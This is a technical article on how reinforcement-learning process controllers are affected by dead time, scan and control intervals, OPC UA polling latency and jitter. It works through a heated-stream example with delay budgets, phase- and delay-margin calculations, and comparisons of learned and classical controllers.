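# Sensitivity of learned process controllers to dead time, sampling rate and communication latency

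## How a learned controller is timed

A learned process controller is a computer program, usually a neural network, that uses measurements from an industrial plant to calculate how far to open a valve or what temperature to set. A training algorithm finds the controller's rules by trial and error, nearly always in a simulation, and engineers then connect the result, called a *policy*, to the real equipment. The simulation may get the timing wrong even if it models the chemistry correctly. On the plant, a measurement may be several seconds old when it reaches the policy, a command may take a while to reach the valve, and the next decision may come sooner or later than it did in training. As a result, a policy that held a temperature steady in simulation can make it oscillate persistently on the plant.

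### The loop and the computers that run it

In one example of a control loop, a steam coil heats water as it flows through a stirred tank, and a pipe then carries the water to its users. A thermometer in the pipe measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the temperature the operators want, the *setpoint*, and opens or closes the steam valve to correct any difference. The water warms or cools, the reading changes, and the controller corrects again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a control loop in terms of a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which here is the valve.

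The controller is most often a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. By a 2002 figure from Desborough and Miller, which *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) repeats, the type covers more than 95% of industrial controllers. A set of chemical engineering lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *High Order Overdamped Processes* (2006), gives the practical form of its rule:

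u = u₀ + Kc · ( e + (1/Ti) ∫ e dt − Td · dy/dt )

Here u is the valve position, u₀ its resting value, y the measurement and e the error (setpoint minus measurement). The first term in the bracket responds to the present error. The integral keeps growing while the error has the same sign, and the last term holds the valve back when the measurement is already moving fast. An engineer tunes Kc, Ti and Td for each loop.

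A large plant can have thousands of valves, and it runs their control loops on a *distributed control system* (DCS), a network of controllers, input/output cards and operator stations. In the arrangement NIST describes, controllers near the equipment each handle one part of the process, while a supervisory computer sends them setpoints and collects their data. A DCS runs each block of control logic, or module, at a set interval. On each run, it reads the inputs, computes the output, writes it, and holds it until the next run. The *scan interval* is the time between two runs of a module, or between two updates of its inputs.

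### Training in fixed steps

The usual way to train a policy is reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for a controller that has to hold a setpoint. At each step the policy receives a *state*, which in this design contains the current measurement, some earlier measurements and actions, and the distance from the setpoint. It returns an *action*, such as a valve position, and the algorithm adds random noise so that training also covers actions the policy would not currently choose. The process then produces its next measurement, from which a formula calculates a *reward*, in the simplest case the negative of the absolute error. The algorithm adjusts the network to favour actions expected to earn more total reward. Each episode ends after at most 200 steps, and a new one begins. Spielberg and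 colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated processes.

The simulator's settings determine how much time each step represents. *PC-Gym*, an open-source collection of simulated chemical processes from Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), includes a stirred reactor whose 25-minute episode has 60 steps. Its *control interval*, the time between two of the policy's decisions, is therefore 25 s. An extraction column in the same collection has 60 steps in 60 hours, or one decision an hour. When the training program calls `.step()`, the simulator integrates the process equations forward to the next decision and stops. Each policy trained for 50,000 steps, which for the reactor is about two weeks of plant time, in intervals of exactly 25 s. The reactor's two differential equations contain no delayed term, so a new cooling-water temperature starts to affect the reactor as soon as the policy chooses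 it.

The simulated reactor advances only when the program calls it, so its temperature stays the same whether the computer takes a millisecond or an hour to choose an action. This program structure builds in the assumption, without anyone having to state it, that reading, computing and acting take no time and that the plant then advances exactly one control interval.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this arrangement turn-based and note that it suits board games, where the position doesn't change while the player decides. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, say it makes two unrealistic assumptions, that the time between decisions is fixed and that the environment can pause while the policy computes. In the real-time alternative of *Finding the Time to Think*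 (2026), the environment advances at fixed intervals and applies a default action if the policy's action hasn't arrived in time. For a valve, the natural default is to stay where it is. This work comes from outside process control (Ramstedt and Pal experimented on simulated robots and driving, Riemer and colleagues on Game Boy games), but it criticizes the same training loop.

Computing time may not matter for a plant that takes minutes to respond. Spielberg and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and an ordinary computer evaluates a network of that size in far less than a second. Communication adds further delay, because the measurement has to travel from the sensor through the DCS to the policy, and the action has to travel back.

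Conventional control has a similar problem. Cervin (2003), in *Using Jitterbug to Derive Control Loop Timing Requirements*, observes that engineers normally design a digital controller for a fixed sampling period and perhaps a fixed computing delay, and that the finished system seldom meets either condition. But an engineer tuning a PID loop often starts by moving the valve on the real plant, recording the reading and fitting a simple model to the curve. As the MIT OpenCourseWare notes explain, the fitted model includes the behaviour of the valve and sensor as well as the process. If the test runs through the DCS, the model also includes the DCS's delays. A simulator written from mass and energy balances includes only the delays its developer thought to include.

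### The timing quantities on a heated stream

Suppose the heated stream flows through a 200-litre tank at 2 litres a second. The thermometer is 10 metres down the pipe, and the water moves through the pipe at half a metre a second.

When the steam valve is opened a little, the water in the tank starts to warm at once, but gradually, because cold water keeps flowing in and all 200 litres have to change temperature. This gradual response is called a *lag*. Its time constant is the volume divided by the flow, here 100 s. A simple lag completes 63.2% of its change after one time constant, according to instrumentation.co.za.

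The thermometer shows no change yet, because the warmer water has left the tank but still has 10 metres to travel, which takes 20 s at half a metre a second. The delay between an action and the first measured response is called *dead time*. A Siemens note on controllers lists "transport lag" and "distance-velocity lag" as other names for it, although with a lag in the strict sense, the response begins immediately. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give a mixed tank as an example of a lag and a pipe as an example of dead time.

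When the warm water reaches the thermometer, a DCS that reads the input once a second may take up to a second to register the new value. This delay comes from the scan interval rather than the plant's physics. According to King in *Practical Process Control Part 28*, a DCS might scan every second or two, while an on-stream chromatograph, which analyses samples of the product, delivers a result only every several minutes.

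Suppose the policy runs on a separate computer and decides every 5 s. For each control action, it fetches the reading, computes a valve position and sends it back, and the DCS writes that position to the valve. The total time this takes, say 3 s, is the *latency* of the action. Part of it falls before the policy has its measurement (*observation delay*) and part between the decision and the valve (*action delay*). Latency and dead time have different causes. Slower water flow increases the dead time, usually 20 s, but leaves the latency at 3 s, while other traffic on the network increases only the latency.

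Latency usually varies from step to step, and the gap between decisions can vary too. This variation is called *jitter*. For example, latency might be 2 s at one step and 4 s at the next, and the gap might stretch from 5 s to 6 s because the computer was busy. Cervin measures jitter as the largest latency minus the smallest, which is 2 s in this example. He also distinguishes a delay in reading the input from variation in the time between reading and output, since a loop may tolerate more of one than of the other.

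### The example plant

The example plant from here on is the heated stream without its computers. It has a dead time of 20 s, a lag of 100 s and a gain of 1. This gain means that opening the valve by one more percentage point eventually raises the reading by 1% of the thermometer's range.

Open the valve by one point at time zero and hold it there. For 20 s the reading does not change. Then it starts to climb, fastest at the beginning and ever more slowly after that. It has covered 18% of its final change at 40 s, 63% at 120 s and 95% at 320 s. After the dead time the curve is 1 − e^(−(t−20)/100), and the plant obeys the equation

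100 · dy/dt + y = u(t − 20)

where u and y are now deviations from their resting values. Control engineers usually write the same thing as a transfer function, which turns the differential equation into algebra by means of the Laplace variable s:

G(s) = e^(−20s) / (100s + 1)

The exponential in the numerator represents the pipe, the denominator represents the tank, and the gain of 1 multiplies the whole expression. Real plants have many tanks and pipes, but the MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe this form, first order plus dead time, as suitable for many chemical processes, since a long row of small tanks responds much like one pipe followed by one tank. A dead time of a fifth of the lag is also unremarkable, because King writes that in most processes the dead time is small compared with the lag.

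A simulator with a control interval of 5 s turns the plant into a rule for getting from one step to the next:

y(k+1) = 0.951 · y(k) + 0.049 · u(k−4)

The number k counts steps, and the dead time is now four steps. At any step, the current reading does not yet reflect the last four actions. This is one reason to include past actions in the state, as Spielberg and colleagues do.

### Moving the valve or moving the setpoint

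A *direct* policy replaces the PID controller and sends the valve its position, while a *supervisory* policy sends a setpoint to the PID controller, which still controls the valve. On the heated stream, a direct policy might output "valve at 43%". A supervisory policy might output "62 °C", and the PID loop would then find the valve position and keep adjusting it at every scan. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between regulatory control, which holds process variables at their setpoints, and setpoint scheduling in the layer above it.

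The best-known direct policy controls a distillation column at a chemical plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves on the column about every 15 minutes to keep a level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the team first built a dynamic simulator from plant data instead of letting the algorithm learn on the column. Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that co-developed the algorithm, announced the controller's official adoption after a field test of almost a year. These accounts come from the supplier and its customer, but most learned controllers have had far less time on a working plant.

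Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a supervisory policy on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Every 180 s, the policy switches two combined heat and power units and a boiler off or to one of two preset temperatures, and sets a heat store to charge, discharge or idle. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, still runs the pumps, valves and temperature loops, and restores the old rule-based control if a storage temperature leaves its limits. The training simulation includes this local logic, which is necessary because the PID loops are part of the plant that a supervisory policy controls. The 180 s interval was chosen to make the simulation fast and the control problem simpler for training. The study did not examine whether it is short enough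 to capture the network's dynamics. The policy ran stably on the real network but performed well below its level in simulation, and many differences besides timing could explain the gap.

### Where training and plant part ways

A *timing mismatch* is any difference in delay, interval or jitter between training and deployment. The example plant's step rule shows what each difference changes.

With *added delay*, every action arrives late by the same amount. Put the 3 s of latency into the loop and a new valve position misses the first 3 s of its 5 s interval, during which the old one still applies. The rule becomes

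y(k+1) = 0.951 · y(k) + 0.020 · u(k−4) + 0.029 · u(k−5)

and more than half the weight has moved to an older action. From the measurements alone, nobody could tell this loop from one with a 23 s pipe and instant computers. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) imitates such a delay on simulated benchmark tasks by making the system respond to the action from n steps earlier.

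With *a changed interval*, the policy decides more or less often than it did in training. If the interval is 10 s instead of 5 s, the example plant's rule becomes y(k+1) = 0.905 · y(k) + 0.095 · u(k−2). Each action has about twice the effect before the next reading, and the dead time is two steps instead of four, although the tank and pipe are unchanged.

With *varying delay*, the latency changes from one step to the next, so the weights on the recent actions change too. If a message is late enough, the valve can stay at its old position for a whole interval, or the message can arrive just before the one that replaces it.

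## Where delay comes from in a distributed control system

The 3 s latency on the heated stream was an assumption. On a real DCS, latency is a sum of waits, most of them well under a second and a few much longer. The long ones are mostly configuration settings chosen by an engineer, so the total can be estimated before the policy is connected. This estimate comes from following one temperature reading from the pipe to the policy and back to the steam valve.

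### One reading on its way round the loop

The thermometer has to warm up before it can register warmer water, which adds a small lag. Some sensors are slower than others. A pH electrode in the simulated loops of Emerson's *DeltaV v11 PID Enhancements for Wireless* (2016) has a lag of 6 s. The transmitter, which converts the sensor's signal into a standard one, can add another lag, because engineers often set it to smooth out noise. A smoothing filter with a time constant of 2 s follows a steadily rising temperature 2 s late. Strictly speaking, this lag isn't dead time, but the distinction hardly matters when the tank's own lag is 100 s. McMillan explains in *Ask the Automation Pros* (2024) that the usual first-order-plus-dead-time model treats every time constant except the largest as dead time.

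An input card then converts the signal to a number. Wired inputs update often, every 50 ms in an example in *How to use wireless for control* (Blevins and Peterson, 2015), and a delay of that size is negligible compared with the other delays. The DCS module that uses the number runs less often. Rockwell Automation's *PID Instruction Timing* suggests about every 250 ms for a pressure or flow loop and every second or longer for a temperature loop.

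A PID controller inside the DCS would compute its output at this point. A policy on a separate computer needs a *gateway*, a program or device that copies readings out of the DCS and carries actions back in. Many gateways use OPC UA, a standard protocol for exchanging data between industrial equipment from different makers. Once the policy has the reading, its calculation adds little delay. Model predictive control, which optimizes a series of future moves at every step, takes longer. According to the textbook *Tuning and Control Loop Performance*, the industrial version runs at most once a second and computes for much longer than a PID controller, which makes it the largest source of dead time in very fast loops.

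The action travels back through the gateway, waits for the DCS module to run again, and reaches the valve. Air pressure has to build before the valve stem moves, and friction may hold the stem until the force is large enough. McMillan puts the minimum dead time of any loop with a control valve at about 1 s. Very small moves can take longer, and Emerson's *Control Valve Dynamic Specification* warns that this variable dead time can keep a loop oscillating without an outside disturbance.

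### Half an interval, a whole one, or one and a half

A DCS module that runs once a second can take up to a second to register a change in temperature. Changes can come at any moment between runs, so the average wait is half a second. Control Global's *What is the Best PID Execution Time?* (2012) gives the general formula, in which a stage that runs every T seconds adds an average delay of T/2 plus its calculation time. The formula applies to the gateway and the policy as well as to the DCS.

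Greg Shinskey, a veteran of PID control, explains the half interval with a digital clock in Control Global's *Cascade, Scan Time, PID Tuning* (2013). A clock that shows only hours and minutes is on average half a minute slow. But Shinskey counts a full scan of delay for a control loop, because he assumes that a digital filter averages the input over the scan period. The average represents the middle of that period, so it is half a scan old when the filter outputs it, and holding it until the next update adds another half scan on average. McMillan, who answers the same reader, counts only half a scan because he leaves the filter out. Controlguru also counts a full interval, partly out of caution, since a larger estimate of the dead time leads to a less aggressive controller.

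An at-line analyser adds more delay. It draws a sample from the pipe and takes a full cycle to analyse it, so each result is one cycle old when it appears and two cycles old when the next one replaces it. The average age is 1.5 cycles, the figure McMillan uses, so an analyser with a 60 s cycle adds about 90 s. The total delay is higher because McMillan counts the time the sample takes to reach the analyser separately.

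Wireless transmitters measure and send at nearly the same moment, so the average delay they add is only half an interval. Their intervals are long, though, because each message uses battery power. Blevins and Peterson say that a battery life of five to seven years generally requires an interval of 8 s or more. Emerson gives 8, 16, 30 and 60 s as common settings, which correspond to average delays of 4 to 30 s.

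### How long an OPC UA connection takes

Measurements on test equipment show that the connection itself is usually fast. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes a gateway between old industrial controllers and a secure network. On a laboratory testbed, 14,287 readings took between 2.6 and 24.7 ms to pass through the gateway, whose own processing took about 0.02 ms. The paper also calculates that a client polling a device directly every T seconds may hold a value up to T seconds old, plus the transmission time. A gateway that also polls every T seconds raises this limit to as much as 2T plus two transmission times, depending on the relative timing of the two polls. With 5 s polls, a value could be 10 s old even though the network needed only milliseconds.

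Delay also depends on load. Siemens' *Help for Planning Plants with PCS 7 OPC DA /OPC UA* (2015) reports tests on PCS 7, the company's DCS. When an outside client requested 8,000 values a second from each of two controllers, the longest reaction time between the server and a controller was 18 ms. At 50,000 values a second, requests queued up and the reaction time reached about 4 s. Schneider Electric's *OPC UA Server Performance* gives average read and write times between 3 and 350 ms for two industrial controllers, depending on the configuration and the number of values. *OPCUA Server Configuration 5* reports that a request for 1,000 values from another Schneider controller took more than 7 s in the largest configuration.

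The actual polling cycle can also be much longer than the configured interval. Vuorinen (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Polling-Based OPC UA Client-Server Communication in Industrial PLC Systems*, built a testbed modelled on a pharmaceutical plant, with a Siemens controller polling an OPC UA server. Message round trips took about 3 ms under light load. But the controller started its poll timer only after it finished processing the previous read, and the processing time grew with the number of values. With 300 values, a setting of 250 ms produced a cycle of 884 ms, and halving the setting to 125 ms shortened the cycle only to 758 ms. Near the controller's limit, a setting of 10 ms produced a cycle of 2,135 ms, so a simulator using the configured interval would have understated the cycle by a factor of more than 200.

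A long polling interval may be a default setting. According to Siemens' *Configure the Polling Rate*, the OPC UA client in polling mode reads its values every 10 s by default, which adds an average delay of 5 s. The connection's latency is also worth measuring in operation. The reinforcement learning system for a steel forge described in *Smart Manufacturing* (2025) includes a service that constantly writes and reads one value on the OPC UA server to check the latency. This check detects a slow connection but does not measure how long a reading waits to be polled.

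### A delay budget for the heated stream

Suppose the DCS scans the thermometer once a second, the gateway polls the DCS every 5 s, the policy decides every 10 s, and the network and the policy's calculation together take 1 s. These numbers are illustrative, but all are plausible for a plant.

| Stage | Interval or duration | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| DCS scan | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Gateway poll | 5 s | 2.5 s |
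| Policy's control interval | 10 s | 5 s |
| Network and calculation | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | | **9 s** |

The loop's dead time rises from 20 s to 29 s, and whether the loop stays stable depends on how aggressively the policy acts. If a change just misses every scan and poll, the added delay is close to 17 s. The budget leaves out delays in the sensor, transmitter and valve, since a PID loop would have those too. It also leaves out the action's wait for the next DCS run, which would add another half second.

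Most of the 9 s comes from two intervals that are not synchronized. If the policy requested a fresh reading from the gateway for each decision, the 2.5 s would be eliminated and the total would fall to 6.5 s. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* likewise proposes synchronizing the two sides of its gateway. A faster processor for the policy would save at most a fraction of the last second.

Of the 9 s, only 4 s is a timing mismatch between the simulator and the plant, provided the interval on the plant really is 10 s. The policy has already trained with the other 5 s, because in a simulator that advances in 10 s steps it also can't respond to a disturbance until the next decision. The relevant delay is 9 s for comparing the policy with a fast PID loop and 4 s for checking whether the simulator matches the plant.

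Replacing the thermometer with an analyser that has a 60 s cycle would add 90 s of delay. Before counting any other delay, this would raise the dead time from 20 s to 110 s, which is longer than the tank's lag. Engineers call such a loop *dead-time dominant*. Emerson Exchange 365's *Deadtime Dominance* lists analyser cycles among the typical causes, along with conveyors and badly chosen execution intervals.

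### How short a scan interval should be

Practitioners have rules of thumb for choosing the scan interval. McMillan recommends starting with 10 to 20% of the loop's total dead time, which is 2 to 4 s for the example plant's 20 s of dead time. Michel Ruel, another control engineer, gives about a tenth for loops that have to reject disturbances, and Mark Darby gives 10 to 25%.

An older rule, from about 1975, asks for ten samples per process time constant, which would allow 10 s on the same plant. Peter Morgan, a control system consultant, tested both values in a simulation that he describes in McMillan's column. His process has the same dead time and lag as the example plant, and he tuned the PID controller for the strongest possible rejection of disturbances. With a scan interval of 4 s, performance did not noticeably suffer. With 10 s, the temperature strayed further from the setpoint after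 a disturbance and the oscillations took longer to die out, which Morgan considers possibly unacceptable for some applications. He also gives an upper limit for the increase in peak error. If the disturbance arrives just after a scan, the peak grows by a factor of at most

(θ + Δt) / θ

where θ is the dead time and Δt the scan interval. That is 1.2 for 4 s and 1.5 for 10 s, and the actual increase is usually smaller.

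The 1975 rule ignores dead time. Brian Hrankowsky, who remembers similar factors from his college textbooks, attributes this to their origin in electrical engineering, where dead time matters less than in process plants. A 10 s scan interval isn't always too slow, however. McMillan allows engineers to lengthen the interval after tuning, to about 10% of the integral time Ti. A smoothly tuned controller on the example plant might have a Ti of 100 s, which would make 10 s acceptable. McMillan warns that a sluggish controller hides the effect of slow scanning, which reappears when someone later tunes the loop more tightly.

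A policy has no Ti, so this relaxation is hard to apply. Training that rewards only keeping the error small also tends to favour fast, aggressive action, where the stricter rule matters most. The policy's 10 s control interval is half the plant's dead time, well outside the range the practitioners recommend.

Delay worsens control even in a perfectly tuned loop. According to McMillan, when the lag is much longer than the dead time, the smallest achievable peak error after a disturbance is proportional to the dead time, and the smallest achievable accumulated error is proportional to the square of the dead time. Increasing the dead time from 20 to 29 s therefore raises the minimum peak error by about 45% and roughly doubles the minimum accumulated error. Training cannot recover that loss if the delayed measurement is the policy's only information about the disturbance.

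The International Society of Automation (ISA) covers scan intervals in its technical report ISA-TR5.9-2023. Morgan and McMillan (2023) present the report as the groundwork for a standard on PID control, which the industry has never had. Section 4.2.6.5 covers how to choose the interval, and section 7.3 covers how the interval affects performance. In Control Global's *The concealed PID revealed, part 2* (2021), Morgan explains that such guidance is needed because current DCSs let the engineer choose an interval for every loop, whereas early ones ran a few loops at a fixed interval. He adds in McMillan's column that the wider studies in the ISA report suggest slower loops may tolerate longer intervals than his own example does.

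### Repeated readings and sudden jumps

Besides adding delay, an analyser that updates less often than the policy acts distorts any rate of change computed from its readings. Suppose the policy acts every 10 s, the analyser updates every 60 s, and the true concentration rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points every 10 s. The policy receives the same value six times and then a value 0.6 points higher. If its state includes the change since the last step, that change is correct on average but wrong at every step, because it is zero five times in a row and then 0.6 points, six times the true change per step.

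Adding earlier measurements to the state, as Spielberg and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. In a simulator that delivers a fresh value at each step, four identical readings in a row nearly always mean that the process is at rest, so the policy will have learned to respond to them as if it is.

Readings can also repeat without an analyser. In one of Vuorinen's tests, the server updated its values every 900 ms but the controller read them every 758 ms, so the controller received an average of 62 duplicates in five minutes. In another test, the controller read more slowly than the server updated and missed about 70 updates in four minutes. Operators at the pharmaceutical plant had seen duplicates in their data, which Vuorinen traced to mismatched cycles rather than lost messages.

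Ordinary PID controllers have the same problem, as Emerson describes. The integral term adds the last known error at each run, so the valve keeps moving even though no new measurement has arrived. When one does arrive, the derivative term treats the whole change as if it had happened within one run. If the controller runs every second and the analyser reports every 60 s, the computed rate is 60 times too high and the valve position spikes. A policy whose actions are *changes* in valve position could drift as the integral term does, repeating a correction it has already made.

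*Enhanced PID* algorithms avoid this by calculating the integral and derivative terms only when a new measurement arrives. Emerson's version, PIDPlus, divides the change in the error by the time since the previous update, so a 60 s change counts as a 60 s change. For the integral term it uses a filter:

F(new) = F(old) + (O − F(old)) · (1 − e^(−ΔT/Ti))

Here F is the integral term's contribution to the valve position, O is the controller's previous output and ΔT is the time since the last update. The filter never moves past O, however long the wait, whereas an ordinary integral keeps growing as long as the error persists. If Ti equals the lag of the process, the filter also follows the expected response of the process during the wait. The controller still runs often, perhaps every half second, so it can respond to a new setpoint at once and use a new measurement soon after it arrives.

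Blevins and Peterson recommend that the controller use the timestamp the transmitter sends with each value to tell when a measurement is new. Some DCSs instead treat any change in the value as a new measurement. This fails if a filter sits between the transmitter and the controller, because the filtered value keeps changing after the measurement has stopped changing.

The evidence for PIDPlus comes mainly from Emerson, which sells it. In the company's simulation of a flow loop with 16 s updates, PIDPlus reduced the accumulated error after a disturbance by 45%. The ordinary PID controller had a tenth of the gain, because it would otherwise have oscillated severely. The simulated vessel temperature loop is closer to the example plant, because its dead time of 12 s is also a fifth of its lag. After disturbances in that loop, PIDPlus brought no improvement with 30 s updates but reduced the accumulated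 error by about a third with 60 s updates. Blevins and Peterson, both Emerson employees, also report tests with real pipes and valves in a flow laboratory in Iowa. With the tuning from the wired loop, PIDPlus kept the loop stable with wireless updates every 8 or 16 s and moved the valve 47 times less often. *PID control using wireless measurements* (Blevins, Nixon and Wojsznis, 2014) likewise reports control as good as with a wired PID loop.

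Enhanced PID removes the extra error from treating an old reading as a new one, but it does not shorten the delay itself. A disturbance that begins just after an update can still go unnoticed until the next one. A policy can have the same protection if its designer adds the age of each measurement to the state and computes rates over the actual time between updates. The simulator must then hold and release analyser values as the plant does. Alternatively, the policy can run only when a new result arrives, which follows Shinskey's advice to match the controller's interval to the analyser's and synchronize the two.

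## How much added dead time a learned controller tolerates

The delay budget for the heated stream came to 9 s, and an analyser would add another 90 s. Whether the loop stays stable with the added delay depends on how strongly the policy reacts. For a linear controller, a short calculation is enough to determine this.

### Why a late correction feeds an oscillation

Feedback damps a swing in water temperature if the valve closes while the water is too warm. If the temperature swings up and down once every 250 s, a dead time of 20 s makes each correction 8% of a cycle late, or 29 degrees of phase. If the swing takes only 63 s, the same dead time is nearly a third of a cycle, or 115 degrees. Once all the shifts around the loop add up to half a cycle, the valve opens while the water is too warm, and the corrections reinforce the swing.

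The tank also shifts the swing, but never by more than a quarter of a cycle, and it shrinks fast swings. The pipe doesn't shrink swings, and its shift grows without limit as they get faster. The online course notes *Delay and delay margin* give the frequency response of a delay of τ seconds as e^(−jωτ). Its magnitude is always 1 and its phase is −ωτ radians, where the frequency ω is 2π divided by the period of the swing.

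In a simple loop, stability depends on the phase lag at the *gain crossover frequency*, where an oscillation returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. If it also returns half a cycle late, it sustains itself. The *phase margin* is how much more lag the loop can take at that frequency before this happens. A companion page, *Stability margins*, gives an example with a phase margin of 45° at a crossover of 0.8 radians per second.

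An extra delay of τ seconds uses up ωτ radians of the phase margin. The *delay margin*, the extra constant delay a stable loop can take before it becomes unstable, is therefore

delay margin = phase margin in radians / gain crossover frequency

In the example, the phase margin of 45° is 0.785 radians, and dividing it by the crossover frequency of 0.8 rad/s gives a delay margin of 0.98 s. Without the conversion to radians, the result would be 56 s, 57 times too long. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, as a springy mechanism can, the delay margin is the shortest of the delays calculated for them. If oscillations at every frequency come back smaller after one trip around the loop, there is no crossover and no constant delay can destabilize the loop.

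### The heated stream at three gains

Suppose training has produced a policy that acts like a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term), with an integral time of 100 s. This equals the tank's lag, so the two cancel in the calculation and leave only the pipe and an integrator. For such a controller, Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, derive the gain

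Kc = lag / (plant gain · (τc + θ))

where θ is the dead time and τc is the time constant the engineer wants for the controlled loop. For tight control they recommend setting τc equal to θ. On the heated stream this gives Kc = 100/(20 + 20) = 2.5, and the whole loop becomes

L(s) = 0.025 · e^(−20s) / s

The size of this expression is 0.025/ω, so the crossover frequency is 0.025 radians per second. The integrator shifts the swing by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the pipe adds 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 radians. This leaves a phase margin of π/2 − 0.5 = 1.07 radians. Dividing by 0.025 gives a delay margin of 42.8 s.

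| Controller gain | Crossover (rad/s) | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 61° | 42.8 s |
| 5 | 0.05 | 33° | 11.4 s |
| 10 | 0.1 | −25° | unstable |

Doubling the gain removes nearly three quarters of the delay margin. The crossover frequency doubles, so the 20 s of delay already in the pipe and each second of added delay both cause twice as much phase lag there. *Delay and delay margin* gives a more extreme example, in which raising the gain tenfold cuts the margin from 3.49 s to 0.296 s. *7.8. Summary*, a section of a process control textbook on O'Reilly, recommends a phase margin of at least 60°, which only the lowest of the three gains provides.

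For this family of controllers, the delay margin is 1.57 · (τc + θ) − θ. Increasing τc, the closed-loop time constant the engineer chooses, by 1 s therefore adds about 1.6 s of delay tolerance. The gain of 5 corresponds to a τc of zero, which means the controller is tuned to bring the temperature to its setpoint as soon as the dead time ends.

With the thermometer's 9 s of added delay, the policy with a gain of 2.5 still has a phase margin of 48° and works much as before. With a gain of 5, the margin falls to 7°, which is stable in theory, but the temperature would oscillate for many cycles of about two minutes each after every disturbance. The analyser's 90 s of added delay would destabilize both loops.

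The policy with a gain of 10 is unstable even without added latency, because it tolerates at most 15.7 s of total dead time and the pipe alone has 20 s. Yet it performs best of the three in a simulator without the pipe. There the loop is an integrator, which is stable at any gain, and the error after a setpoint change shrinks with a time constant of 10 s, compared with 40 s for the gain of 2.5. If the reward is the negative of the absolute error, as in the simplest design of Spielberg and colleagues, the total penalty with a gain of 10 is a quarter of that with a gain of 2.5. Training would raise the gain further, until it was limited by the valve, the length of the time step or a penalty on valve movement.

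### Five controllers on three simulated plants

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) reports delay margins for trained networks. It compares four learning algorithms with linear quadratic integral control (LQI), a classical method that uses a plant model to calculate the feedback gains that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. DDPG and TD3 each train a network that always returns the same action for a given state. PPO trains a network that draws its action from a probability distribution, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the plant and plans with it. The reward was the negative of the sum that LQI minimizes, so all five controllers had the same objective.

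The three simulated plants were a stirred chemical reactor whose output first moves the wrong way after each action, a pair of masses joined by a spring (a standard test problem since 1992), and the steering of a small underwater vehicle. The table gives the rise time (from 10% to 90% of a setpoint change) and the delay margin, both in seconds.

| Controller | Reactor: rise | Reactor: margin | Two masses: rise | Two masses: margin | Vehicle: rise | Vehicle: margin |
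|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LQI | 3.90 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| DDPG | 2.30 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| TD3 | 1.70 | 1.58 | 2.50 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 2.10 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.42 |

On the reactor, the classical controller, LQI, had the largest delay margin but was also the slowest. The margins shrank in exactly the order in which the controllers got faster. TD-MPC2 responded six and a half times as fast as LQI, and its delay margin was a little less than half as large.

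The order reversed on the two masses, where LQI was the fastest controller and had the smallest margin, 0.17 s, while TD3 was the slowest and had the largest, 0.52 s. The paper concludes that TD3 handles time delays more effectively. A simpler explanation is that TD3 acted more gently, since its largest control signal was 1.18, compared with 3.14 for LQI. On the underwater vehicle, LQI was again the slowest and again had the largest margin.

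Comparing the controllers two at a time gives ten pairs per plant, or thirty in all. In 28 of these pairs, the slower controller had the larger delay margin. The two exceptions were on the two-mass plant, where DDPG was slower than PPO and TD-MPC2 but tolerated less delay than either.

### Learned or merely fast

An earlier study, *Model Free Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Controller for Setpoint Tracking of Non-minimum Phase Systems* (Tavakkoli, Sarhadi, Clement and Naeem, 2024), seems to support the view that learned controllers are inherently fragile. It compared LQI with two DDPG controllers on a simulated plant that also moves the wrong way at first. LQI had a delay margin of 0.85 s, and the two learned controllers had margins of 0.55 s and 0.08 s. The last margin is shorter than the simulation's 0.1 s time step, so an action arriving a single step late would destabilize the loop.

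However, the controller with the 0.08 s margin was linear, with the same structure as LQI and only three learned gains, while the one with the 0.55 s margin was an ordinary neural network. LQI's gains are by design the best ones for the cost both controllers were meant to minimize, so training had stopped at worse gains. The learned linear controller overshot the setpoint by 45%, compared with 21.5% for LQI, and had a larger accumulated error. This is evidence that training can produce a bad controller without any warning that it tolerates little delay, which is a real risk, but it is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

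Speed alone doesn't determine how much added dead time a controller tolerates. The fragile controller took 2.5 s to reach the setpoint and the neural network took 1.7 s, so the slower controller had the smaller margin in this comparison.

*On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (Sarhadi, 2025) gives a clearer example, again from a simulation of the underwater vehicle. A PD controller (proportional and derivative terms, no integral) took 2.79 s to reach the setpoint and had a delay margin of 0.22 s. A gentler PD controller took 8.67 s and still tolerated only 0.26 s. DDPG was faster than either, at 1.12 s, and tolerated 0.41 s. Model predictive control took 2.19 s and tolerated 1.96 s, nearly nine times as much as the first PD controller.

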